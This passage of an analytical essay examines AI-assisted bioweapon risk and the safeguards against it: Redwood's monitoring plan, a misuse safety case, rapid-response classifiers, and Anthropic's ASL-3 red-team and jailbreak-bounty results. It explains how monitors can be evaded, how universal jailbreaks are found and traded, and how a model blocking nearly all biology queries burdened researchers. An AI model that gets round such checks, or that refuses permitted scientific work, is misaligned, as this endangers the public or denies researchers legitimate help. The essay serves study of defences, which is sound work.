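By the same arithmetic, noticing the outbreak four weeks earlier would reduce the number of cases at the start of the response by a factor of 16, which is why disease surveillance through hospitals, laboratories and sewage is valuable. Detection is harder if the agent is new. Radical Numerics, a startup, says its AI model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens, according to a Wired article listed by Homeland Security Newswire.

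DNA synthesis screening works earlier, after the dangerous answer but before the weapon is complete. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a sequence looks dangerous and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. Jason Gammack, who works for one of these companies, calls the arrangement largely an honour system in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. A company that skips the checks may win the order, and one careless supplier can undo the others' screening. AI may also help people redesign a sequence so that it no longer resembles anything on a screening list.

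The US government has tried to address this last problem with a standard that, from 13 October 2026, would require companies to look for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they resemble nothing on a government list (Ram, 2026, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*). Eleven days before the deadline, the government had still not published the promised guidance. A Senate bill introduced in January would make screening compulsory (National Law Review, 2026, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*).

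All these measures could reduce deaths, perhaps by millions. They make an attack less likely to become a catastrophe and may discourage attackers who would expect to fail. But they cannot bring back people who die before the response takes effect, or reliably restore the health of survivors with lasting damage. Recovery from a biological attack means that society continues and later patients live, which repairs much less of the harm than a refund does.

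### The sceptical reading

Sceptics can point out that biological attacks are very rare even though textbooks, scientific papers and search engines have been available for decades. David Manheim, the founder of a nonprofit that works on long-term risks, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that most people don't want to commit terrorism, and those who do rarely have the expertise and resources for a biological weapon.

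On this view, an AI model mostly supplies information that was already easy to find. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that unleashing a deadly agent is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. Practical judgement comes from experience, and the novices in the 2025 trial did not acquire enough of it from a chatbot. Experts and practised forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks, about five times the actual share. They also overestimated the internet group, but still expected a large gap between the two groups, which did not appear.

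That mistake should make people cautious about impressive test scores. A sceptic can add that one bad answer should not be called irreversible, because every later barrier remains in place after a jailbreak. The attacker may fail in the laboratory, a supplier may refuse the order, the agent may not spread, and doctors may contain it if it does.

Restrictions can also lead to deaths. Scientists quoted by SFist warn that limiting AI's help with biology could delay new drugs. The same research produces the vaccines and tests that a country would need after an attack. If AI barely raises the chance of an attack but helps medicine a good deal, strict safeguards could cause more deaths than they prevent.

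The sceptics' case is strongest for novices using 2025 models, because there is direct evidence about them. It is weaker for later models and for skilled people, where there are no reassuring laboratory results. The rarity of past attacks is also poor evidence about the future if attacks were rare partly because would-be attackers lacked skill.

### The worried reading

People who worry about AI think everyone has been protected so far because those who want to cause mass death generally don't know how. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in an essay quoted by Transformer that a powerful AI lends intelligence to "malicious (but otherwise average) people". He expects that if many of them had an easy way to kill millions, one would eventually do it. He adds that trained people might also be able to do more damage than before.

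On this view, it is not very reassuring that the information is already public. Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, told Transformer that getting a synthesised answer to one typed question is starkly different from searching for the pieces oneself, probably without success. Models have also improved quickly at the troubleshooting that novices find hardest. On a test of practical virology problems, experts scored about 22% in their own fields. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in early 2025, according to TIME, and later models scored 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times.

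The laboratory trial doesn't settle the matter either, because an average can hide the people who matter most. Five novices completed the core tasks with only the internet and a good laboratory. An attacker might resemble them more than the other 71, and might be far more persistent. The trial also didn't cover people with some training, who can ask better questions and recognise wrong answers. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). Such use doesn't prove that anyone intended an attack, but it suggests that developers have to consider experts as well as novices.

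Those worried about this risk object most to waiting for proof, because convincing proof that AI enables novices to cause an epidemic might come only from an actual epidemic. If millions of people could die, even a small and uncertain increase in the probability could justify a large effort to prevent it.

This argument has gaps too. Amodei's "sooner or later" depends on the chance per person staying above some floor while defences improve, as Schneier's 2013 forecast did. Nobody knows reliably how many people would try, and if the probabilities are guesses, multiplying small ones by millions of deaths can justify almost any restriction. Better trials would narrow the disagreement about uplift, but they could not measure how many people want to use it.

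The post for METR proposes that, in the meantime, a developer run a thorough laboratory trial about twice a year and use quicker tests between trials. It argues that a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the company can tighten the safeguards once a trial reveals a problem. A company can do that with a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. The post accepts that the proposal fails for such releases and when the stakes between trials are intolerably high.

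## Two proposals for living with breakable safeguards

An AI developer could let some dangerous answers through and still prevent an attack, if building a weapon takes many such answers and someone stops the user before he has enough of them. A single bad answer would then count as residual failure, much like a single stolen payment, and the developer would need near-certainty only in preventing a completed weapon. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, proposed a way to do this in January 2024. In May 2025, researchers from Redwood, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere proposed a way for a developer to show that such an arrangement was safe enough.

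### Redwood's plan

Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* starts from the concern that developers may fail to build a model that always refuses. Researchers had made slow progress in ten years of trying to make AI systems resist deliberate attack.

In the proposal's scenario, a few people want to make a biological weapon but keep getting stuck, as Aum Shinrikyo did. They would need the equivalent of many hours of expert advice to get past their difficulties. Redwood takes this to mean at least hundreds of queries to the model, and possibly thousands.

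The developer would first leave the riskiest biology out of its main model's training data and check that the model could answer few questions about it. Scientists who needed help with biology would use a separate model, at perhaps five times the price, after proving their identity with a passport or similar document. Several different AI checks would screen the conversations on that service, and human experts would read the most suspicious ones. If the experts found an attempt at bioterrorism, or even at jailbreaking the model, the developer would ban the user permanently. It would also report suspected terrorists to the FBI.

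The biology model would refuse dangerous requests too, but Redwood did not consider this a key part of the plan. It thought refusals would be good enough if they were about as reliable as those of GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of 2023. The consequences of a failed attempt matter more. If each attempt might lead to an attacker losing his only account and getting a visit from the police, he gets far less practice at finding wording that works.

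### Catching one query in twenty

Suppose the human experts have time to read only one in every 1,000 queries to the biology service, and the AI checks pick out a competent attacker's dangerous query only 5% of the time. This would be a poor filter for a single query, but an attacker who needs 100 answers has to get past it 100 times. If each query has an independent 5% chance of getting him caught, his chance of finishing is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The company has a slightly better than even chance of catching him within his first 14 queries.

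The same formula explains why a small yearly risk becomes a large one over a century, but here the repetition helps the defender.

It stops helping when there are many attackers. If 200 people each need 100 queries, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is about 70%. Redwood raised this objection itself and answered that the company should tighten access as attempts increase. It suggested requiring the company to either close the biology service or make its monitoring much more reliable once the FBI has more than three open investigations into people trying to make biological weapons with the company's models.

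The rule could help a great deal. If the attackers come one after another, and the company closes the service as soon as it catches the fourth, the chance that one of them succeeds before then is about 2.3%. The rule would work less well if dozens of attackers were active at once, or if the FBI took months to open a case.

Both the catch rate and the rule depend heavily on how many queries an attacker needs.

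| Dangerous queries needed | Chance of catching a given attacker | Chance that someone succeeds before the company catches a fourth attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 2.3% |
| 30 | 79% | 62% |
| 10 | 40% | 97% |
| 1 | 5% | over 99.9% |

If ten queries are enough, about six attackers on average will have succeeded by the time the company catches its fourth. Redwood said in a footnote that as few as one to 30 queries might be dangerous if a model occasionally gave a very good answer, such as a strong overall idea for an attack. It thought such answers probably didn't help much, but conceded that the disagreement might depend on this. The proposal's main writer said he was not a biosecurity expert and did not know whether "many hours of advice" was the right assumption.

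The 2025 laboratory trial gives that assumption some support, because most novices failed even with weeks of access to the leading models. But a trained biologist might need only a few answers. The number of answers needed may also fall as models improve, because users will have fewer mistakes to ask follow-up questions about.

### When every check fails at once

The 99.4% also depends on the checks failing independently. Suppose that half of all attackers have a 10% chance of being noticed on each query, and the other half have a method that defeats every check. The average catch rate per query is still 5%, but the company would catch only about half of the attackers, nearly all of them from the first group. Even if the attack took 1,000 queries instead of 100, the company would still catch nobody who had the method.

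Redwood accepted that its plan would fail against a user who could consistently get past both the model and the monitoring. It hoped to make this very hard by using different kinds of checks and by banning people before they could learn what worked. It also proposed testing the plan with several red teams, groups that attack a system on its owner's behalf. Each team would include experts in both biology and language models. The plan would pass only if no team could make about 50 varied dangerous queries without the company very probably catching it.

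Even if 30 such teams all failed, the success rate among similar teams could still be as high as one in ten under the 3/n rule. That result would help determine whether the monitoring works at all, but it would offer little assurance for a service that might attract hundreds of attackers.

The experts also need to review flagged queries quickly, because a user whose query is read a week late may already have the rest of the answers. Redwood suggested pausing accounts with many flagged queries until someone could review them. The plan offers no protection once people can download a model and run it themselves, so Redwood wanted developers not to release models that made biological weapons substantially easier to build, at least until there were strong defences elsewhere.

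### O'Gara's case for robustness

Redwood's proposal began as a reply to Aidan O'Gara, an AI safety researcher who had called for more work on robustness, an AI system's ability to behave correctly while someone is trying to make it fail. He pointed out that Claude 2 had misbehaved in 2.1% of attempts under one kind of attack but 61% under another. After ten years of research on image recognition, the most robust systems still got about three in ten images wrong on a simple ten-category test under a limited attack.

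O'Gara liked Redwood's plan but objected that its monitors were also AI systems with the same weakness. The only monitoring that didn't depend on robust AI was having people read everything. He estimated what this would cost for a chatbot with a $20 monthly subscription. At 300 queries a month and 15 seconds a query, a reviewer earning $5 an hour would cost $6.25 per user per month, and one earning $15 an hour would cost $18.75. Software that reliably dismissed 99% of queries as harmless would cut this cost by 99%, but in published tests attackers often fooled such detectors at least half the time.

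Redwood replied that the attackers in those tests had probably been free to keep trying, and that its own monitors had to catch only one dangerous query in 20. O'Gara agreed that the technology of the time could probably do that. He was less confident about later systems, especially those that accept images and are therefore harder to defend, and could imagine attacks that got past the monitors more than 95% of the time. Redwood thought some monitors could ignore the images and look only at the model's written answers.

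O'Gara's worry greatly affects the arithmetic. If the catch rate fell from 5% to 1%, the company would catch an attacker who needed 100 queries only 63% of the time. Robustness also affects whether one method can defeat every check, which the calculation leaves out. Redwood agreed that more robustness would help a lot, so by the end they disagreed mainly about how much robustness the plan required.

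O'Gara also noted that nobody had publicly built or tested such a defence. He suggested a simulation in which a company looks for 100 malicious queries among a trillion, with a limited budget for human review. Reviewing one query in 1,000 would mean reading a billion queries, which helps explain why Redwood wanted to put biology in a separate, much smaller service.

### Why Redwood would tolerate more cybercrime

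Thousands of people already hack for a living, so unless a model is far better at it than they are, it adds to the harm mainly by making their work cheaper. Redwood estimated that a company trying to keep the damage below $100 million might only need to keep the number of cybercrime queries below 100,000, assuming $1,000 of damage per query. Its experts could then read perhaps one query in 10,000, and the company might not ask most users for identification unless the estimated damage passed some limit.

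This reasoning suits fraud and routine hacking, where damage builds up gradually and the company has time to notice. It is much less suited to worms, which are self-spreading programs such as NotPetya. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, published by the research organisation GovAI, included a small survey of cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters. Their median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled when they assumed that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop elite methods of breaking into computers.

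One such worm would do a hundred times the damage in Redwood's example, even if it took only a few queries to write. The number of queries is therefore a poor guide to how much damage the worst cyberattacks would do. But companies can usually rebuild their networks afterwards, so getting this estimate wrong would mostly cost money.

### A safety case built on attackers' time

Redwood's calculation depends on how many times an attacker has to ask. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, instead consider how long he needs to get past the safeguards. If it takes long enough, most people will give up or run out of time before they can do any harm. According to the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the purpose of this approach is to connect the results of safeguard tests with decisions about whether and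 how to release a model.

The safety case is for a hypothetical developer that wants to show its AI assistant adds less than a stated amount of expected harm. It covers novices, defined as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the novice works on it for more than two weeks.

The developer first asks experts to write a set of harmful requests that represent the work of making the weapon. A red team then tries to get useful answers from the protected assistant, and the developer records how much time each member spends per fulfilled request. Red-team members receive bonuses for success and own no shares in the company, so they have little reason to hold back. The developer tests account bans separately by estimating how long a banned user would take to regain access, and adds this time to the total.

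FAR.AI, another AI safety organisation, has since published a broadly similar measurement for real models. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each model and type of misuse. Some safeguards held up well, but others took little time or money to break. A terrorist who gives up on one company's model might therefore try another company's.

This creates a problem for the safety case, which counts only the harm that one assistant adds. If attackers can already use a rival's poorly protected model, a developer can truthfully say that its own assistant adds little harm. Every developer might say the same, even if their models together added a great deal of harm.

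### The uplift model

The red team's results go into what the paper calls an uplift model. The expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average harm from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how long people keep trying, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds, so the integral is the average chance of success over all attempts. The developer calculates R once without the assistant and once with the protected assistant, and the difference is the uplift.

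Safeguards enter the model by using up time. Suppose a novice needs r answers and can use Q of them per month, so that the work takes r/Q months with an unprotected model. If getting past the safeguards takes a further E(r) months, then

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

He has the same chance of success as before but reaches it later, if he hasn't given up.

As an invented example, suppose ten novices a year try to make a weapon. Five give up after three months and the other five after a year, and each success would kill 100,000 people. The safeguards double the time needed, so a novice gets as far in a year with the protected model as in six months with the unprotected one.

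| Assistant | Success in three months | Success in a year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.1% | 500 |
| Unprotected | 0.1% | 1% | 5,500 |
| Protected | 0% | 0.3% | 1,500 |

The unprotected assistant adds 5,000 expected deaths a year and the protected one adds 1,000, so the safeguards remove four-fifths of the added risk. With a threshold of 2,000, the developer could release only the protected version. But if 100 novices tried each year instead of ten, the protected assistant would add 10,000 expected deaths and exceed the threshold. The red team can measure the delay fairly well, but it can't find out how many people would try.

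Published estimates of these inputs are very rough. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, another GovAI report, considers AI that helps an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and plan a worrying attack. It estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. GovAI's web page for the report gives a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% and about 10,000 deaths. These figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic in the report and 2 million on the web page. Neither estimate seems unreasonable, so it is difficult for a developer to choose between them.

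### A worked estimate: three months against one

A developer cannot rely only on pre-release tests, because many more people look for jailbreaks after release. Clymer and colleagues would therefore also require the developer to keep paying red teams to attack the assistant for as long as it is in use, and to update its risk estimate as they find new methods. If the developer expects the risk to pass the threshold, it would have one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

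The paper simulates the worst case to check whether a month is short enough. Novices start their attempts at random times, and then a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. The risk rises gradually, because even with full access to the model the novices still have weeks or months of work to do. With the paper's example inputs, the risk passes the threshold three months after the jailbreak appears, so a developer that responds within a month has time to spare.

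This result depends most on how long a novice needs once the safeguards are gone. If the risk passes the threshold after three months and the developer takes one month to respond, the developer has up to two months to learn of the jailbreak. If the risk passed the threshold after one month, the developer would have to learn of the jailbreak immediately. If it passed after two weeks, the response would be two weeks late even if the developer knew from the first day. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such fast-moving threats as an open question.

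The three-month figure comes from illustrative inputs, so it is not a finding about real weapons. The simulation also assumes that a new jailbreak does not change how many people attempt misuse. A widely publicised jailbreak might well lead more people to try, and the risk would then pass the threshold sooner.

### What the threshold leaves out

Developers have mostly described their biological thresholds in words, which they would first have to convert into a number. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) shows how much interpretation those words allow. Under one version of its policy, Anthropic acknowledged that many models already gave "significant help" with novel weapons if one read the phrase literally, but judged that its own model had not crossed the threshold.

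The threshold in the safety case is also an average, so it gives no extra weight to tail risk. A developer could add a separate limit on the probability of the worst outcomes, though it would be even harder to show that the assistant met it.

The argument covers only novices, so the developer must also show that the assistant could not add much risk in any other way. That claim was plausible for the models of early 2025, but it would be harder to make about models like Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic thought could probably speed up a well-funded team of experts.

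Many of the supporting claims rest on expert judgement, including the claim that the uplift model, if anything, overestimates the risk. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and warn that too much caution would also do harm by "crying wolf". Their safety case is therefore far from an assurance-level guarantee. But it requires the developer to write down its assumptions, so that others can see which ones the conclusion depends on. It also gives the developer a reason to restrict access before anyone has been hurt.

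### Rapid response

The hypothetical developer retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. Redwood had suggested something similar in 2024, using software to monitor forums where people share jailbreaks. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) developed the idea into a method and tested it in *Rapid Response*. They wanted an alternative to perfect safeguards because outsiders had publicly broken even some of the best defences within hours of release.

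The researchers tested six kinds of jailbreak on three models, each with a classifier that checked what users typed. They gave the defence one successful example of each kind. A language model then wrote about 1,000 similar examples, and the researchers retrained the classifier on these and on harmless queries. The success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for jailbreaks of the same kind, and by a factor of more than 15 for altered versions that the classifier had not seen. The classifier refused only slightly more harmless queries than before.

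Most of the improvement came from the generated examples. Retraining on the original jailbreaks alone left an average attack success rate of 12%, while adding the generated ones reduced it to about 1.3%.

This is penetrate and patch at its best, because defenders can use one failure to protect against a family of attacks within a day or so. But Peng and colleagues chose the altered versions in advance, and they acknowledge that people who knew how the system worked might design attacks against it.

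Later work has concentrated on finding the first example. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) tested a detector that keeps learning as jailbreaks change, along with a separate method for spotting unfamiliar kinds. The second method caught 4.1% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful answers and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless queries. Its catch rate is close to the 5% in Redwood's example, but its false alarm rate is ten times as high. The paper suggests using it to flag possible new threats for human analysts, not to retrain classifiers automatically.

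*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a classifier in commercial use that went through six rounds of updates. The system searched live traffic for failures and found new jailbreak techniques and harmful subjects that the classifier did not cover. Such a system can keep learning, but a user may already have the harmful answer by the time the system finds the failure.

### If the first misuse comes before the first detection

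Redwood's rule about FBI investigations takes effect only after the company has caught someone. Rapid response needs an example of the jailbreak, and Peng and colleagues assumed in their experiments that the developer could recognise a harmful answer after the user had received it. They say that rapid response alone may be inadequate when a single answer can directly cause substantial harm.

Suppose an attacker has a jailbreak that nobody else knows about, and the company has a constant chance of discovering it each day, with discovery taking a month on average. If he needs the model for three months, his chance of finishing before the company discovers the jailbreak is e^(−3), or about 5%. If he needs it for two weeks, his chance is about 61%. If discovery took three months on average, even the attacker who needs three months would have a 37% chance.

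A company can reasonably expect early warning of dangerous jailbreaks in many cases. Most people who find jailbreaks mean no serious harm, and the company may first learn of a dangerous one when someone boasts about it, claims a reward or uses it for something trivial, such as making the model swear. The company's own red teams may also find the jailbreak before anyone misuses it. Clymer and colleagues want developers to buy jailbreaks on black markets when a novice could afford them.

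These warnings are less likely when the jailbreak works only for biology, or when the person who finds it has a strong reason to keep quiet. Continuous red teaming is valuable here because it measures how hard the safeguards are to break, even when there are no known incidents.

If an attack did come first, the company could search its stored conversations, block the jailbreak and perhaps help the police find the attacker. That might prevent a second attack, but it would not help the victims of the first. If a few answers would be enough for an attack, the developer would have to prevent those answers by keeping the knowledge out of the model or limiting who can ask. Redwood's plan already does some of both, and for such harms those parts would matter more than the 99.4%.

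## Anthropic's biological weapons safeguards since May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic applied several of these ideas to a commercial model, Claude Opus 4. It released the model with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons, offered to pay outsiders who found jailbreaks, and prepared to retrain the classifiers in response. It expected some jailbreaks to succeed, even though the harm it wanted to prevent was irreversible.

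Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the decision to adopt these safeguards as precautionary. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but tests could no longer rule that out. The company also admitted that its first attempt would "almost certainly not be perfect".

### What "robust" was supposed to mean

AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, was a set of protections in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk. It applied to models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One part covered theft of the model, and the part on misuse required Anthropic to make the model "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" these abilities.

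To meet that requirement, Anthropic had to satisfy several criteria, none of which included a number. It had to map the threats, build several layers of defence, test them with red teams, fix jailbreaks promptly and monitor the results. It also had to vet any users who received looser safeguards and protect the model equally well when another company hosted it.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains how the company interpreted the word "robust" in its policy. Anthropic thought nobody could yet estimate the risk of an AI-assisted attack with any confidence, so it did not set a numerical target. It planned to identify the most likely routes by which AI could help someone get a biological weapon, and to put "significant obstacles" along them. It acknowledged that others might read the policy as requiring safeguards that always worked, but rejected that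 reading. It argued that the rules on monitoring and fast repairs made sense only if the defences could fail, and that a stricter standard's burdens would far outweigh its benefits.

This is a fair reading of the policy, but Anthropic wrote the standard, interpreted it and concluded that it had complied. Unlike the nuclear limits of 1968, "significant obstacles" is not a standard that anyone can clearly fail. However, almost anyone could find a universal jailbreak for most AI models at the time, so even an imperfect obstacle was a considerable improvement.

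The first classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anthropic did not intend the safeguards to stop jailbreaks that worked on only a few questions, or to hide single facts that anyone could look up.

### The layers of protection

When someone sends a message to a protected model, one classifier checks the message and another checks the answer as the model produces it. Either can stop the exchange. Slower, more powerful classifiers later search the records for jailbreaks that got through, so the company can learn of a problem even though the user already has the answer.

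Anthropic pays between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, depending on its quality. It calculated that a skilled person who took 50 hours to find a very good one would earn $520 an hour. It also hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen account keys. Organisations with a legitimate need can apply to use the model without the classifiers.

Once Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it can often build a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and test it in an hour or two, though deploying it may take days. The company expected to fix many jailbreaks within one to ten days, but a fundamental weakness could take months. In one test, it retrained a classifier on variations of the earlier half of a large set of red-team attacks, and the success rate of the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. This test is somewhat harder than one in which researchers choose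 the variations themselves, but the later attackers had not seen the new classifier and so could not adapt to it. Retraining also raised the false alarm rate on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

The best evidence on how hard the classifiers were to break came from a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four managed all eight. Anthropic estimated that those four needed 50 hours on average and at least 33 each. People who had answered seven questions needed at least three more hours for the last. Participants also got automatic feedback on the quality of their answers, which a real attacker would not have.

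But Anthropic protected Opus 4 with different classifiers, which were smaller and tuned to raise fewer false alarms. It acknowledged that they might therefore be easier to break. Further testing before the release found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and the company said it had fixes for all of them.

### From this evidence to "sufficient"

Anthropic assumed an attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It thought the attacker would most likely rely on a good universal jailbreak that could be found with an internet search. It expected such jailbreaks to be generally available "1 day out of 5–10, or less", which is at most about 37 to 73 days a year.

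Anthropic also considered six other routes, which it judged unlikely without giving probabilities. The attacker might discover a jailbreak himself, get a secret one from someone else, abuse a trusted account, steal the model, use a copy that someone else had stolen and released, or piece together what he needed from innocent-looking questions.

If jailbreaks are available only one day in ten, the protection this gives depends on how the attacker needs to spread out his questions. If he needs help on 30 separate days, as problems come up in the laboratory, he would need about 300 days to get it and might well give up. This is the kind of delay that Clymer and colleagues wanted developers to measure. If he could ask everything in one day, he would need only one day with a jailbreak, and with an independent 10% chance each day, he would have a 96% chance of getting one within a month. In practice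 the available days would probably come in runs, because a jailbreak keeps working until someone fixes it. He might wait longer, but he would then have several days to ask his questions.

Anthropic recognised that a novice might get a good plan quickly and carry it out without further help, but said it could not confidently judge how likely this was. It left such cases out of its main analysis because it thought an attacker with months to spend would benefit much more from continuing advice. It believed the safeguards would still help against quick attacks, but found it "harder to be assured" of this.

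The argument is therefore reasonably good for the slow attack and much weaker for the quick one. Anthropic promised to review it at least once a year and to act within 30 days if an important assumption changed, but an attack might be the first sign that an assumption was wrong.

### What the unprotected model was worth

Opus 4 needed strong safeguards only if its help was valuable to a would-be attacker. To test this, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Specialists at Deloitte graded the plans.

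| Help available | Average score | Compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model | 42% | 1.70 times |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53 times |

Anthropic had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, while five times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below the lower limit, but Anthropic applied ASL-3 because the result was too close to that limit to rule out the danger. This was sensible, since with such small groups the true figure could easily have been above 2.8.

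The scores measure how good experts thought a plan was, not how likely it was to work. Every participant made at least one critical mistake, including those who used Opus 4. A written plan also leaves out laboratory skill, materials and persistence. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 laboratory pilot in which Claude gave no detectable benefit. It had only eight participants, who did surprisingly well on basic procedures with or without AI. The much larger 2025 trial found the laboratory work harder and the benefit of AI uncertain.

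### What a jailbreak was worth

Counting successful jailbreaks shows how often the safeguards fail, but not how much each failure helps an attacker. Anthropic ran a small trial to measure how much one jailbreak helps, and published it as an appendix to its safeguards report.

The company recruited 24 people with a scientific or technical education but no experience in biology, and divided them into three groups of eight. They had up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. One group had only the internet, another had an unprotected model, and the third had a protected model and a tool that automatically applied a jailbreak developed by an expert.

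The group with the unprotected model did significantly better than both other groups. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet-only group, even though Anthropic had given the jailbreak group three days instead of two because of technical problems. The jailbreak got past the safeguards, and participants received answers about virology, but it seems to have made the answers much less useful.

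This suggests that even a successful jailbreak may do limited harm. But a trial with eight people in each group could easily miss a moderate benefit, and Anthropic warned against assuming that other jailbreaks would degrade answers as much. In the public challenge, jailbreaks produced less detailed answers than an unprotected model did on seven of the eight questions, probably in part because people moved on as soon as an answer was good enough to pass.

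Later tests supported the warning. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how two jailbreaks affected Opus 4's score on a difficult multiple-choice science test, where guessing would score 25%. The model normally scored 74.2%. One jailbreak reduced this to 32.3%, but the other reduced it only to 49%, leaving the model with about half of its advantage over guessing. The researchers thought attackers could probably find other jailbreaks that preserved more of it.

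Unlike a bank setting the limit on a card, an AI developer does not choose how much a jailbreak weakens its model. The same loss of ability also gives less protection if the model was more capable to begin with. A jailbreak that made Opus 4 almost useless to a novice might leave a much stronger model quite helpful.

### Harder to break, but not unbreakable

In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested. But when it compared two leading models released six months apart, its experts needed about 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the later one.

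AISI did not name the models, so the difference cannot be credited to any particular company's safeguards. The ratio also does not show whether the second model was hard to break in absolute terms. If the first jailbreak had taken 15 minutes, the second would have taken ten hours, which would deter a casual user but not a determined one. AISI also found that protection varied greatly between developers and between types of request. It cautioned that getting a model to answer may not indicate real risk, because the answer may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use. Anthropic's jailbreak trial tried to measure this same gap between getting an answer and real risk.

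Anthropic published results for its newer classifiers in January 2026. Cunningham and colleagues paid red-team members to look for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. They counted a method as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's on at least six of the questions.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Methods that worked on all eight questions |
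|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for messages and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A cheap classifier that refers suspicious cases to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | None in the paid programme |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | None |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found the one high-risk vulnerability after 30 hours. The researchers report that nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on all eight questions. But in a footnote they define it as one that consistently works on a majority of the questions in a field. By that definition, the method that worked on at least six of the eight would arguably count.

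The final system had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt, but the numbers are too small to show that it was the strongest. Assuming each attempt was independent, testers would have had about a 48% chance of finding at most one such vulnerability if the final system had been as easy to break as the one before it, and about a 12% chance if it had been as easy to break as the oldest system.

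The third system shows that a clean test result can be misleading. Paid testers made 569,000 attempts on it without finding a method that worked on all eight questions. But Cunningham and colleagues disclose that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and much effort. The 3/n rule can put an upper limit on the success rate of people like the paid testers, but the outside experts were more skilled at finding jailbreaks. The paid testers made only about a third as many attempts on the final system.

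The clearest gains were fewer false alarms and lower computing needs. During December 2025, Anthropic ran the final system on real traffic without letting it block anything. It would have refused 0.05% of requests, compared with 0.38% for an early research version. It also needed about a fortieth of the computing power of the single classifier in the second row. These gains make it easier for a developer to protect every conversation.

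### The cost to biologists

A refusal rate averaged over all users understates how often refusals affect people whose work resembles what the classifiers are built to detect. A virologist may see refusals all day even if an accountant never sees one.

The burden on legitimate users rose sharply with Claude Fable 5, a much more capable model that Anthropic launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic explained its reasons in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The model could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks, and Anthropic thought it might give malicious users abilities they could not find elsewhere. Harmful and beneficial work can also look alike. People who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent, and scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril after isolating toxic components of snake venom.

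When the classifier blocked a question, the service passed it to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability, so users still got an answer, but not from the model they had chosen. Anthropic knew that this would frustrate legitimate users, but the alternative was to delay the whole model for weeks or months while it improved the classifier. In effect, biologists were inconvenienced so that everyone else could use the model sooner.

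In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it. In the company's tests, this reduced the number of biology questions passed to the weaker model by about 85%. People could now ask about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology with far fewer interruptions. Anthropic said the new version would still generally catch dangerous requests, but did not report in its post how many it missed.

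Professional researchers gained much less. Fable 5 continued to block questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic conceded that it "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". This gives some support to scientists' earlier warnings that restrictions on AI could delay new drugs. Most of the harm from a bad biology classifier would fall on patients who wait longer for a treatment or on the victims of an attack, whereas the shoe shop in the earlier example bears its own losses from missed frauds and lost sales.

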